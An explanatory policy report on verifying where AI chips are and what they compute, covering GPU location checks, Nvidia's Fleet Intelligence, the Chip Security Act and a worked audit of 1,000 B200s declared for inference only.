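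A server can use a GPU's response time to verify that the GPU is nearby, but not that it is far away, because the owner can add delay but cannot make the signal travel faster. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a GPU that answers within 2 ms can be at most 200 km away. The GPU should sign the reply with its own key, because otherwise a computer near the server could answer for a GPU on another continent. Each millisecond the GPU spends preparing the signature adds 100 km to the maximum distance.

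Nvidia first released its monitoring software as an optional service. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install an open-source agent, which sends data on their GPUs' location, use and health to Nvidia's cloud platform, and that Nvidia cannot use the agent to disable a chip. Jacobs judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling because an owner could decline to install it.

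On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software, now called Fleet Intelligence, for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites to check that products are where they should be.

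The requirement is useful against a neocloud that quietly moves its chips, because the missing reports would draw attention, but a smuggler who buys through a front company that is not a neocloud does not have to install anything. The announcement does not specify whether the reported location comes from signal delays or from the customer's own records, which an auditor should treat very differently.

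### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal on chip location is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would also require chip makers to pass on credible information about diverted chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

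The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, among them "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice because owners could move chips before a predictable visit. Shavit's design depends on random sampling for the same reason. The word "periodic" allows the department to require surprise visits but doesn't oblige it to.

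The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account, which rests on conversations rather than documents and had not been confirmed by Nvidia. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible in general, although tracking a cooperative customer's chips is much easier than tracking a smuggler's.

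The Act was close to becoming law at the start of December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other chip export measures. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

As described, the Act would require owners to account for where their chips are but not for what they compute, and owners could comply without turning on confidential mode. The AI Overwatch Act, another measure in the package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also includes provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips in data centres elsewhere. A location check cannot detect this remote use because the chips do not move.

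### Trusting Nvidia

All of this evidence depends on Nvidia, which certifies the GPUs, signs their firmware and publishes the expected measurements. Nvidia's rack switches also have certificates that chain to an Nvidia authority and expected values that Nvidia supplies, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*.

This is tolerable for a US regulator, which can investigate Nvidia and has legal power over it, but a treaty partner has neither advantage. A Chinese inspector checking American data centres would have to assume that the US government had not compelled Nvidia to sign false firmware or certify a GPU that does not exist. Shavit raises the same concern about a chip maker that colludes with the owner. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether its location features could give the United States a back door, which Nvidia denies.

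Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which evidence to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because breaking into any one system would expose the model and the test. Petrie and colleagues would make the guarantee processor open source and have all parties monitor its production. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the most distinctive advantages of such guarantees in agreements between states, where Nvidia's assurance alone is least likely to be enough.

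### What confidential mode hides from inspectors

Confidential mode can make it harder for a regulator to rely on cloud providers to report customers who train large models. A provider that rents out B200s in confidential mode cannot see the customer's program or data, and it cannot identify the workload from performance counters because the mode disables them.

The provider still knows who the customer is, how many GPUs it rents and for how long, and how much data enters and leaves. Power use also remains visible, although a regulator using Kimpson's method would need to record permitted work with confidential mode on, because the mode changes the timing of work on the GPU. This information might be enough to identify a customer who needs closer scrutiny. It matters more now that the Commerce Department has begun restricting remote access to clusters that could train advanced models, under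 a rule that Nvidia says it is applying worldwide.

To learn more without reading the customer's data, a regulator could require an attested monitoring program inside the CVM that reports only agreed facts, such as the number of training steps. Because the program would be written to government requirements and run alongside the customer's secrets, the customer should be able to inspect its source code and reproduce the build. The owner also learns from these reports, for example how much business a service is doing from its daily token counts, so the regulator should collect totals for long periods rather than detailed logs.

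### An owner declares 1,000 B200s as inference only

Suppose a company tells a regulator that it uses 1,000 B200s only to serve models. The GPUs are in 125 eight-GPU servers with Intel TDX. The regulator and the company agree on a CVM image that can load declared models and answer prompts but contains no training program. The regulator collects the following evidence, most of which depends on software that does not exist yet.

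| Evidence | What it supports | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 signed GPU reports, matched with sales records | The owner has these genuine B200s | GPUs bought through another company or smuggled |
| 125 CPU quotes showing the agreed image | Each server started the agreed program | Quotes forged with an extracted CPU key |
| Hourly checks, signed with a key that exists only inside the running CVM | The same CVM kept running between checks | Any time that a server spends outside the image |
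| Hashes of the weights, taken at random times | The GPUs held the declared models | Changes that a flaw in the serving program let the owner hide |
| Current probes that the regulator owns | The GPUs were not training | Training that resembles inference, or a corrupted reference recording |
| Random site visits | The servers are in place and their seals are intact | Tampering that leaves no marks |

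The hourly checks make gaps visible, because a restart ends the CVM and destroys its signing key. The regulator still has to decide how many gaps to accept. If the servers in a 1,000-GPU cluster spend 2% of their time on restarts and maintenance, the evidence leaves out 7,300 GPU-days a year, about twice the 3,640 H100-days that Shavit gives for training GPT-3. An owner would struggle to use this time for one large run if it came in scattered minutes, but could schedule "maintenance" on a hundred GPUs at once. The regulator should therefore look at when the gaps occur as well as how long they last.

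The current probes would need tuning, because one false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one GPU, but the same rate across 1,000 GPUs would produce about 2,700 alarms a day. The number might be lower for a busy fleet, since Kimpson's one false alarm came while the GPU was idle. The regulator could also ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when many GPUs raise them at the same time, as they would during a large training run.

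If Nvidia added Shavit's snapshot firmware, random inspections could catch a hidden run without checking every GPU. Suppose the owner trains on 100 of the 1,000 GPUs for 30 days, and each GPU stores a snapshot every ten days on average. The chance that a participating GPU has at least one snapshot is 95%, so a randomly chosen GPU has a 9.5% chance of holding evidence. The chance of finding at least one such GPU among 24 is:

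1 − (1 − 0.095)^24 = 0.91, or 91%

Shavit assumes one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so checking 24 a month would take less than a third of an inspector's time. Catching a run on a single eight-GPU server would take about 300 checks a month. The method therefore suits large runs, and a regulator worried about a small fine-tuning job would need to rely on the image and the probes.

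The owner's main loss is throughput. At an overhead of 3%, a fleet of 1,000 GPUs loses the output of 30. To replace it, the owner would need 31 more GPUs, which means buying four eight-GPU servers. At the $30,000 that Chrapek and colleagues give for an H100, those 32 GPUs would cost $960,000, and B200s probably cost more. The 3% assumes well-tuned software and long answers. At the 13–27% that Yin and Wang measured with vLLM's default settings, the owner would lose the output of 130 to 270 GPUs, and would have good reason to resist the rule until somebody had tuned the software.

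Even perfect evidence that a chip ran inference would leave some uses unchecked. The owner could generate millions of answers with the declared model and use them to train another model on undeclared GPUs. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip cannot detect how people use its outputs.

Checks on the 1,000 declared GPUs cannot detect undeclared ones, so the regulator has to look for those by other means, such as sales records, electricity use and informants. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that senators passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their information. The bill's sponsor cites at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each. At $30,000 per GPU, a $100 million transaction would buy about 3,300 chips, more than three times the declared fleet.
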